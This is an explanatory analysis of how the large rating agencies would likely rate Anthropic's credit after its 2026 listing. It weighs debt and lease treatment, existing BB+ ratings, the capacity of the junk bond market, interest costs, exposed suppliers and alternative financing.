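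Anthropic's business is hard to grade. It has thousands of large customers and revenue 13 times that of a year earlier, but most of those customers can leave at any time. Standard and Poor's also looks at the level and stability of profits, and Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of the first three quarters of 2026.

The business grade may depend on how risky the agency considers the AI industry. If it calls the industry "high risk", a company with a strong or satisfactory competitive position gets a business grade of "fair". If it calls the industry "moderately high risk", the same company gets a grade of "satisfactory" and can carry much more debt before its rating falls to junk.

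### What counts as debt

To compare a company's debt with its earnings, an agency first has to decide what counts as debt. S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2019), a separate document on financial ratios, starts with the company's borrowing, adds its leases and subtracts cash it could quickly use to repay debt.

The document generally measures debt by the amount borrowed plus unpaid interest, so Amazon's notes would count as about $6.2 billion, not the $130.5 billion in Anthropic's September accounts. The agency also typically removes disclosed changes in fair value from earnings, so Anthropic's $104 billion loss would have little effect on its rating.

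S&P Global Ratings does not normally treat a promise to buy goods or services as debt before the supplier has delivered them, which keeps much of the $900.9 billion out of its debt calculation. Under its guidance, however, some take-or-pay contracts can count as debt if the buyer has to pay the minimum unconditionally. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon nothing until their capacity is ready, so those contracts probably do not qualify yet. The argument for counting them becomes stronger once the capacity is ready, because Anthropic then owes the minimum whether or not it uses the computing.

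In rare cases, the agency also treats a service contract as a lease if it works like one. It may increase the debt it counts for leases that look artificially short, usually to at least three times the next year's rent. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX could cost $3.1 billion a month, so this rule would add about $112 billion of debt if the agency considered the contract a lease. That is true even though Anthropic can leave the contract in early 2027. The agency can skip the adjustment for equipment that a company won't need for long, and Anthropic's plan to replace its short-term computing would support an exemption.

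The other two agencies also look beyond ordinary borrowing. Fitch Ratings' *Treatment of Operating Leases in Corporate Analysis* (2015) includes leases in its main measures of debt. Moody's Ratings (2026) found that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had signed $662 billion of leases that had not yet started, equal to 113% of their combined debt as Moody's measures it.

Allwork.Space's *Moody’s Signals Rethink Of CRE Risk Exposure* (2026) reports that Moody's was considering special adjustments to its debt figures because of these leases. Anthropic would be badly exposed to such a change. At the end of June, its own leases that had not started came to $321.4 billion, which was 52 times what it had borrowed and nearly half the combined total for the five much larger companies.

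### An estimate of Anthropic's starting rating

One of Standard and Poor's main ratios is debt divided by EBITDA, a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual write-down of what it owns). The agency does not deduct pay in shares from these earnings. It does not deduct rent on leased chips either, because it already counts the lease as debt.

Anthropic's adjusted operating income, a rough substitute for EBITDA, was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or about $10 billion a year. The table shows the effect of the chips from Big Sky and North Star arriving, with $98 billion of lease debt. It also includes about $5 billion still owed to Amazon and assumes rent of $25 billion a year ($20 billion of repayments and $5 billion of interest). If income from the chips just covers their rent, EBITDA rises to $35 billion.

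| | After the share sale | Chips delivered, cash spent | Same, but chips earn half their rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt after subtracting cash ($ billions) | None | 103 | 103 |
| EBITDA ($ billions a year) | 10 | 35 | 22.5 |
| Debt divided by EBITDA | 0 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Starting rating if the business is "satisfactory" | A or A- | BBB or BBB- | BB |
| Starting rating if it is "fair" | BBB or BBB- | BB+ | BB- |
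| Starting rating if it is "weak" | BB+ | BB | B+ |

The ratings follow the agency's standard scale, on which financial risk is "minimal" for a ratio below 1.5, "intermediate" from 2 to 3 and "aggressive" from 4 to 5. They are rough because the table leaves out data centre leases, any further chip deals and growth in the rest of the business. Doubling Anthropic's other earnings to $20 billion would lower the middle ratio to 2.3, which is still "intermediate".

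A rating in the BB range therefore fits a "fair" business after it has spent its cash, or a "weak" business even now. Standard and Poor's generally does not subtract a "weak" business's cash from its debt, which puts it at a further disadvantage.

Whether Anthropic can get an investment-grade rating with a "fair" business depends largely on how much cash it keeps. It had about $249 billion after the share sale, more than twice the debt in the table. If its revenue grew 20% a year and it bought no computing beyond its commitments, it would have roughly $172 billion at the end of 2030.

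Anthropic does not plan to save its money in this way. In its October filing, quoted in EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating* (2026), the company expects "a significant use of net cash" for the foreseeable future, because it pays for infrastructure before the computing brings in revenue. A rating agency that takes this forecast seriously will not assume the cash will still be there when the leases begin.

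### Liquidity and financial policy

Anthropic should do well on liquidity, which S&P Global Ratings' *Methodology And Assumptions* (2019) measures by dividing the cash available to a company by the cash it will need. After the share sale, Anthropic's liquidity would be 3.7 times the first year's committed payments, even if its revenue covered only its other costs.

But plentiful liquidity may not raise Anthropic's rating. In a worked example in the 2024 method, "strong" liquidity does not improve a company's rating. The test mainly identifies companies that could run short of cash, so Anthropic's savings help it more by reducing the debt the agency counts.

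Financial policy can lower a rating by up to three steps but raise it by only one. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it was committed to keeping an investment-grade rating. According to 中财网, Anthropic said almost nothing on the subject and warned that it might seek new financing earlier than expected. Anthropic would get better terms on its credit facility with an investment-grade rating, but it has not promised to limit its borrowing to get one.

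### The ratings that exist

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), which is smaller than the three large agencies, rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026 for the Big Sky chip deal. That is one step below investment grade. The outlook was stable, meaning KBRA considered the rating unlikely to change. The rating became public only in October, when the Financial Times obtained documents about it. On KBRA's scale, BB means low quality with a moderate risk of credit losses, according to EconoTimes.

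KBRA had little information. Anthropic gave it figures for revenue and adjusted operating income, annualised revenue for the first quarter, and an internal forecast for the second. Anthropic did not provide free cash flow or EBITDA, so the analysts estimated both. They used a risk score instead of a full financial model. According to 许, KBRA also did not receive the detailed terms of Broadcom's possible $42 billion loan.

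Because of these gaps, the June rating is weak evidence of what a large agency would decide with full accounts. The missing figures could have raised or lowered the rating. Free cash flow turned out to be positive in the first half of the year, which would have helped Anthropic's rating, but the loan would have added to the company's debt.

The October ratings deserve somewhat more weight because Anthropic had a longer record by then and a second agency also rated the debt. For the junior debt in North Star, which depends mainly on Anthropic's own credit, KBRA again gave BB+ but changed the outlook to positive, meaning it thought an upgrade more likely than a downgrade. Morningstar DBRS, another of the smaller agencies, rated the same debt BB, one step lower.

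Companies that arrange a deal usually choose and pay the agencies that rate it, which gives the agencies some reason to be generous. Even so, neither KBRA nor Morningstar DBRS gave an investment-grade rating.

### How expectations moved

In early September, an investment-grade rating still seemed possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that bankers for both companies were pressing for quick investment-grade ratings to gain access to the corporate bond market, as investors grew uneasy about how much technology companies were borrowing.

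The bankers argued that revenue growth, large cash reserves and strong demand outweighed the high cost of computing and how fast AI changes, according to 钛媒体's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级*. Banks earn fees when companies sell bonds, so their confidence is weak evidence of what the agencies thought.

For several months, Blackstone also told other investors that it expected Anthropic to have an investment-grade rating by the end of the year. By 30 October it had lowered its forecast to the BB range. 中财网 reports that guidance from the large rating agencies led to the change.

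This is the best available evidence of those agencies' thinking. Blackstone still had to sell $9 billion of North Star's junior debt, and forecasting a lower rating made that debt less attractive, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk. The report doesn't name the agencies that gave guidance or specify how firm it was. Blackstone said only that Anthropic might not receive an investment-grade rating immediately after listing, which leaves room for a better rating later.

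US technology shares fell to their lowest point of the day after the report, and the Nasdaq 100 index closed down 3.5%. The index had already dropped sharply because of results from Amazon and Intel, so the forecast can explain only part of the fall.

The bond fund managers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* three weeks later also expected a rating in the BB range. They had probably read about Blackstone's forecast, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But by then they had also seen the complete prospectus and the share sale, and they still expected a rating below investment grade.

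Radar Digital reported on 23 November that none of the three large agencies had issued a definitive rating. Apparently none had done so by early December either. Agencies normally rate companies that ask for a rating, and Anthropic may prefer to wait until it has a better chance of investment grade. It did not urgently need to sell bonds after its share sale.

### The arguments for and against investment grade

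Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade bonds at Impax Asset Management, told Bloomberg that Anthropic's balance sheet supports investment grade at its current level of debt. Anthropic could repay Amazon's remaining notes many times over, and its adjusted operating income has been rising. If growth continues near its 2026 pace, its earnings will soon be large compared with the debt from its first chip deals.

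Trzcinka also named three concerns: Anthropic's committed payments, its short operating history and its circular relationships with other companies.

The payments are the most serious of these. Because most of them are firm, a fairly small fall in revenue could cause a large fall in cash flow.

Anthropic's short history makes it hard to predict how the company would do in a bad year. An agency rating an older company can look at how its sales held up in past recessions, but Anthropic has sold AI only during a boom. Even so, its 2026 results changed from a loss to a profit and back to a loss. AI equipment also typically lasts only four to six years, while Anthropic's data centre contracts run for 20.

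Trzcinka uses "circular" to mean that the same companies, such as Broadcom, supply Anthropic, invest in it and help it borrow. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would need help just as its suppliers were losing sales and had less money to spare.

These relationships could also protect lenders. Based on figures from Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the offer price and Google's about $147 billion. Each stake was worth more than the minimum Anthropic had promised to pay its owner for computing. Both companies would therefore have a strong reason to accept late payments if that kept Anthropic in business. But nobody can make them, and their reason would weaken as the shares lost value.

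### Why market value counts for less

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.10 trillion based on the shares outstanding after the offering. The more familiar figure of $1.5 trillion includes shares it may issue later, for example to employees and Amazon. Both figures exceed its $900 billion of commitments, yet some investors doubt that it can pay them.

The ratios Standard and Poor's uses do not include market value, because a company cannot pay interest with it. To turn that value into cash, Anthropic would have to sell new shares, and their price would probably be lowest when it most needed the money.

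Shareholders may also be paying for profits they expect in the late 2030s. Those profits don't help a lender whose loan falls due in 2030 unless other investors still expect them and will provide the money to repay it. Lenders can still infer from a high share price that raising money is easy for now, and the November sale turned some of Anthropic's market value into cash, which an agency can count when it calculates debt.

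### Other companies that spend heavily on AI

SpaceX received investment-grade ratings from all three large agencies before it sold $25 billion of bonds in June. It had rocket and satellite internet businesses as well as its AI business, and it had promised to protect its rating. If Anthropic is SpaceX's Customer B, SpaceX now depends partly on a customer that investors expect to be rated junk.

The price of SpaceX's new bonds fell soon after the sale, which surprised bond traders. Buyers who lost money on them may be more cautious about Anthropic, even if it gets a better rating than they expect.

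A company can have large commitments and still hold a high credit rating. *Off balance sheet on the mind*, by the debt-market news service 9fin, puts Microsoft's leases that have not started at $329.1 billion, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier. That is slightly more than Anthropic had at the end of June, yet Microsoft has long held the top rating of AAA. It can pay for its leases from large, established businesses such as Windows and Office, even if AI disappoints. Across the technology companies that 9fin examined, commitments outside the balance sheet made up 77% of all obligations, compared with close to 100% for Anthropic.

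But the agencies are also paying more attention to these contracts at larger companies. KBRA's *AI Credit* covers seven companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Broadcom, and says the growth of their commitments is increasingly important in judging their credit.

Oracle and CoreWeave are closer to Anthropic's position than Microsoft is. In mid-2025 Standard and Poor's rated Oracle BBB, one step above the lowest investment grade, and CoreWeave B+, three steps below BB+. Both ratings may have changed since. Oracle was borrowing heavily to build AI data centres but had sold business software for decades, while CoreWeave was a young, heavily indebted neocloud. A rating in the BB range would put Anthropic between the two. That seems reasonable, because Anthropic has a short history like CoreWeave's but far more cash and much less debt of its own.

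OpenAI's bankers have also asked the large agencies for an investment-grade rating. Investors expected OpenAI to be worth more than $2 trillion when it listed, but its case looks harder to make than Anthropic's because its reported operating loss was larger than its revenue. An agency that accepted the bankers' arguments for OpenAI would have difficulty justifying a junk rating for Anthropic.

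## What a junk rating would change

A rating in the BB range would add roughly one percentage point to Anthropic's interest rate, or $1 billion a year on $100 billion of bonds. The company could afford that. Finding enough lenders is the harder problem, because far fewer investors buy junk bonds and Anthropic may eventually want to borrow more than they can lend.

### Who could lend less

Insurers and pension funds are among the biggest lenders to companies. They collect premiums and contributions now and pay claims and pensions decades later, so bonds from dependable companies suit them. According to 中财网, many have rules that require them to hold mainly investment-grade debt or that cap their junk debt. Regulators also generally make insurers keep more capital against lower-rated bonds, so insurers have a reason to avoid these bonds even when they are below their limits.

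Suppose a pension fund has $10 billion and can hold up to 5% of it in junk bonds. If it already owns $450 million of them, it can lend Anthropic at most $50 million unless it sells some. If Anthropic's debt were rated BBB-, one step above BB+, the limit would not apply.

These rules usually apply to the rating of the debt rather than that of the company that benefits from it. Most of the debt in Big Sky, the June chip deal, had an investment-grade rating because Broadcom guaranteed it. An insurer that could not buy Anthropic's own bonds under these rules could therefore still help finance its chips.

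When a company loses an investment-grade rating, some funds have to sell its bonds, which pushes the bonds' price down. Anthropic would avoid this because it has no bonds outstanding.

### Whether the junk market is large enough

Radar Digital puts the US investment-grade corporate bond market at $8.6 trillion. Estimates usually put the US junk bond market at around $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic sold $100 billion of bonds, they would equal about 1% of the investment-grade market but almost 7% of the junk market.

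Few fund managers want to depend that much on a single company. One widely used junk bond index limits each borrower to 2% of the total, or about $30 billion in a market of this size. When Ford lost its investment-grade rating in 2020, about $36 billion of its bonds moved into the junk market, one of the largest additions ever. By comparison, Duprey reports that Alphabet, an investment-grade borrower, recently issued $28.7 billion of bonds alongside its quarterly results.

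Some lenders are also already exposed to Anthropic. The junior debt in its two chip deals totals about $22 billion, and the holders of that debt depend mainly on the rent Anthropic pays. They may not want many Anthropic bonds as well.

How much Anthropic needs to borrow depends on its growth. If revenue grows 20% a year and the company buys no computing beyond its commitments, its savings will last past 2030 and it may not need bonds. If it expands as fast as Goldman Sachs expects, it could need well over $100 billion.

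The junk market could probably absorb $25 billion to $30 billion from Anthropic, and more over several years. The markets for bank-arranged loans and private credit could add to this, since each is also worth more than $1 trillion. But raising $100 billion in a year or two would probably require Anthropic to pay a higher yield than other BB borrowers, because it would need so many buyers.

### The cost in interest

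The average yield on BBB bonds was 6.03% on 27 October, according to EconoTimes' *ICE BofA BBB Corporate Index Yield Stood at 6.03% on Oct. 27* (2026). The Financial Times put the rate for borrowers of Anthropic's quality at about 7% that month, just under one percentage point higher.

The average yield for all junk bonds was higher, at 8.21% on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. High-Yield Bond Yield Gap Widens 39 Basis Points Since 2025* (2026). This average includes companies much closer to default than a BB borrower, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic would pay in normal conditions, but more useful as a rough high estimate of what it would pay if it borrowed more than the market could easily absorb.

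| Amount borrowed | Extra interest at 7% instead of 6.03% | Extra interest at 8.21% instead of 6.03% |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $0.2 billion a year | $0.5 billion a year |
| $100 billion | $1.0 billion a year | $2.2 billion a year |
| $200 billion | $1.9 billion a year | $4.4 billion a year |

Even the $1.0 billion may be too high if Anthropic narrowly misses investment grade. The average BBB bond is rated about three steps above the average BB bond, but BBB- is only one step above BB+. That step usually adds more to borrowing costs than other single steps because some investors don't buy junk bonds, but it should still add less than all three steps together.

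An extra $1.0 billion a year in interest is about a tenth of Anthropic's adjusted operating income at the third quarter's pace, and a seventh of the $7 billion annual interest on $100 billion of debt at 7%. Most of that $7 billion does not depend on Anthropic's rating. EconoTimes reports that yields on US government bonds were above 5% in late October, so even very safe companies were paying a lot to borrow.

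The yield gap in the chip deals is much larger, but not all of it is a penalty for a junk rating. In Big Sky, the junior debt yielded 2.75 percentage points more than the senior debt. Part of that gap pays junior lenders for being repaid last, and part reflects the senior debt's guarantee from Broadcom, which is rated several steps above BBB-.

Blackstone's return of more than 10% in October overstates the effect of the rating even more. It is about four points above the average BBB yield, but only about one of those points comes from the difference between BBB and BB bonds. The other three compensate Blackstone for its junior position and early commitment. If Anthropic had been rated BBB-, Blackstone would probably still have wanted around 9%.

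### The rating clause in the credit facility

Under Anthropic's $15 billion credit facility, the banks will release certain guarantees, lift certain restrictions and give up their claim on particular assets if at least two of the three large rating agencies rate the company investment grade, subject to conditions. A single junk rating would therefore not prevent the release.

A guarantee in a facility like this is normally a promise by a company's subsidiaries to repay the banks if the parent does not. The restrictions typically limit further borrowing, or how much collateral the company can pledge to other lenders. Anthropic has no rating from the three large agencies, so the guarantee and restrictions already apply. A junk rating would leave them in place and would not let the banks demand repayment under this clause.

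The clause matters to bond investors because the banks' claims come ahead of theirs. Suppose Anthropic defaults while owing $15 billion to the banks and $30 billion to bondholders. It has $30 billion of assets left and has pledged $20 billion of them to the banks. The banks recover all $15 billion they are owed, and bondholders share the remaining $15 billion, getting back 50 cents on the dollar. If the banks had released the security, both groups would get back 67 cents.

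An investment-grade rating would help bondholders by indicating a lower chance of default and by giving them a larger share of what is left if the company defaults. A junk rating gives them neither benefit, which is why agencies sometimes rate a company's unsecured bonds below the company itself.

The rating also affects what Anthropic pays the banks. 中财网 reports that the interest rate would be 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark if Anthropic were rated A, and 1.25 points above it at BBB-. If Anthropic borrowed the full $15 billion, the difference would be $75 million a year. The margin at BB+ is presumably higher.

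These margins probably understate the risk the banks see in Anthropic. According to Outlook Business' *anthropic may expand credit facility beyond 10 bn ahead of ipo*, Anthropic asked its most active lenders for about $1.25 billion each. Banks that lend more before a share sale often receive more of the work on it, so some may have accepted a low interest rate in return for later fees, which bond investors would not receive.

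### Suppliers that depend on Anthropic

A weak rating would also affect companies that have borrowed to build computing capacity for Anthropic, because their lenders want to know whether Anthropic can pay.

SpaceX has the largest known exposure relative to its size. Anthropic supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, more than the US government did, according to a Bloomberg report described in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). That amounted to $5.03 billion. Anthropic's share had been 19.5% in the second quarter. At full delivery, Anthropic's payments would reach about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost half of SpaceX's revenue if its other revenue stayed the same.

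SpaceX's main risk is that Anthropic leaves, which it can do on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A company that has trouble borrowing has more reason to cut avoidable costs. In June, SpaceX argued in correspondence with the SEC, found by Cape Fear Advisors, that it could easily move the capacity to other customers because AI computing was scarce. This is a good argument if Anthropic loses customers to a rival that then needs more chips, but it fails if demand for AI falls everywhere.

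Broadcom's position would change less, because lenders already rely on its guarantee rather than on Anthropic's rating. But a junk rating would make the guarantee harder to replace. If Anthropic could borrow cheaply on its own, it could sell bonds to pay for future chips, and Broadcom could stop adding to the roughly $72.5 billion it has already guaranteed.

A junk rating would affect smaller data centre builders most. A builder with few assets usually borrows against its tenant's promise to pay rent, so its lenders treat the tenant's credit almost as the builder's own. Outlook Business reports that banks were discussing $15 billion of debt for Nexus Data Centres, which was planning a site for Anthropic in Texas, including a $14 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt. Google was to back the financing, which suggests that lenders would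 not have accepted Anthropic's promise alone, or would have charged more.

Builders without such a backer may struggle to raise money at all. Elon Musk wrote in October that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres. He also expected most of the more than 200 neoclouds to fail or merge, according to 杨 (2026) in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. Musk runs one of their competitors and was arguing that SpaceX was safer, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But Nscale had not raised the money for its Anthropic contract by the day of the listing, which fits his account.

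A junk rating could shrink Anthropic's commitments, because some of its contracts begin only if the supplier finds financing, and lenders may refuse to lend to a supplier whose tenant is rated junk. Anthropic would then have less computing to sell.

### How markets responded

A company's bond prices are the clearest sign of what lenders think of it. Anthropic has no bonds, so the evidence comes from shares and the wider bond market.

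Blackstone's forecast became public on 30 October, when technology shares were already falling for other reasons. The table uses Duprey's figures for six companies that supply computing or chips to AI developers. The first column comes from combining his weekly and monthly changes and includes 30 October.

| Share price change | 7 to 30 October | 30 October to 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −20% | +2% |
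| Amazon | −8% | +8% |
| Broadcom | −13% | −10% |
| Nvidia | −14% | −9% |
| Oracle | −9% | −11% |
| CoreWeave | −38% | −15% |

The forecast cannot have caused most of these losses. CoreWeave had lost more than a third of its value by the end of October, and most of the trading days in that period came before the forecast. In the following week, Anthropic also published its $895.4 billion total. Amazon and Alphabet still rose that week, though each has a contract with Anthropic worth at least $110 billion. Oracle and CoreWeave, which have borrowed heavily to build data centres, fell furthest. Investors seem to have been more worried about AI companies with a lot of debt than about Anthropic.

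SpaceX's shares moved little when Bloomberg identified its largest customer on 29 October. They closed 0.9% lower that day and fell another 1.7% after hours, according to 杨.

Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on Friday 20 November, before the Journal's article appeared, so the article cannot have caused the fall. Radar Digital describes that week as the Nasdaq's worst since 2020, and new shares often fall after a strong first day. By 4 December the shares had closed at $126, 52% above the offer price. Other news outweighed any worry shareholders had about the expected junk rating.

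Bond investors also stayed fairly calm about stronger companies. The extra yield that investment-grade companies pay over the US government rose by only 0.11 percentage points while the S&P 500 share index fell almost 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). The extra yield for companies rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, passed 12 percentage points. A BB borrower is much closer to investment grade than to CCC, but in a worse downturn Anthropic would be in the junk market, where borrowing costs rise faster.

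### Ways around a junk rating

Anthropic has several other ways to raise money. The rates below come from different months and types of debt, so they show only rough differences in cost.

| Source of money | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Chip debt guaranteed by Broadcom | 5.75% in June |
| Ordinary bonds rated BB | 7% |
| Convertible notes sold to Broadcom | 9%, or 13% during a breach |
| Junior chip debt from Blackstone | More than 10% |

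A guarantee gives Anthropic the lowest interest rate, but it ties the company more closely to the guarantor, which can ask for large chip orders in return. Guarantors also have limits. Duprey reports that Nvidia caps its guarantees for data centre partners at $108.5 billion. Alphabet spent $9.07 billion more than it took in during its latest quarter, and Amazon's shortfall over a year was $42.4 billion, so even the richest backers have less to spare than their size suggests.

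Broadcom's $42 billion of notes would let Anthropic put off paying rent in cash, but at a high interest rate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the interest is added to the debt every quarter instead of being paid. After five years, $1 billion borrowed at 9% would have grown to $1.56 billion, or to $1.90 billion at 13%, the rate for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. The 9% rate is two points above that of ordinary BB bonds. This is expensive for notes that Broadcom can convert into shares, because lenders normally accept a lower rate in exchange for that right.

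Private lenders such as Blackstone can commit large sums quickly and accept ratings from smaller agencies. Their loans would cost about three percentage points more than a BB bond, or an extra $3 billion a year on $100 billion. They are therefore useful when a deal must close quickly, but a poor replacement for the bond market.

Selling shares creates no debt and would probably help the rating. At $126 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 794 million shares to raise $100 billion, equal to 6% of those outstanding. At $59, the lowest of the analysts' price targets, it would need about twice as many. Shareholders might accept this to avoid $7 billion of interest a year, but giving up 6% of the company would make little sense if it avoided only the $1 billion a year added by a junk rating.

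Anthropic could also sell some bonds at a BB rating and replace them after an upgrade. On $25 billion, the amount SpaceX raised in June, two years at the higher rate would cost roughly $500 million more. Junk bonds often carry a fee for early repayment, which would add to the cost. The plan works only if Anthropic is upgraded, which would be more likely if it promised to limit its borrowing, as SpaceX did, and bought computing more slowly.

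Waiting to borrow is probably the cheapest option for now. With the Federal Reserve's interest rate at 3.75% to 4%, Anthropic's cash earns perhaps 4%. If it borrowed $25 billion at 7% before it needed the money, it would pay about $750 million a year more in interest than it earned on that money. No bond sale by Anthropic appears to have been reported between its listing and early December. But it cannot wait until its cash is nearly gone, because that cash is one of the main reasons an agency might give it a better rating.
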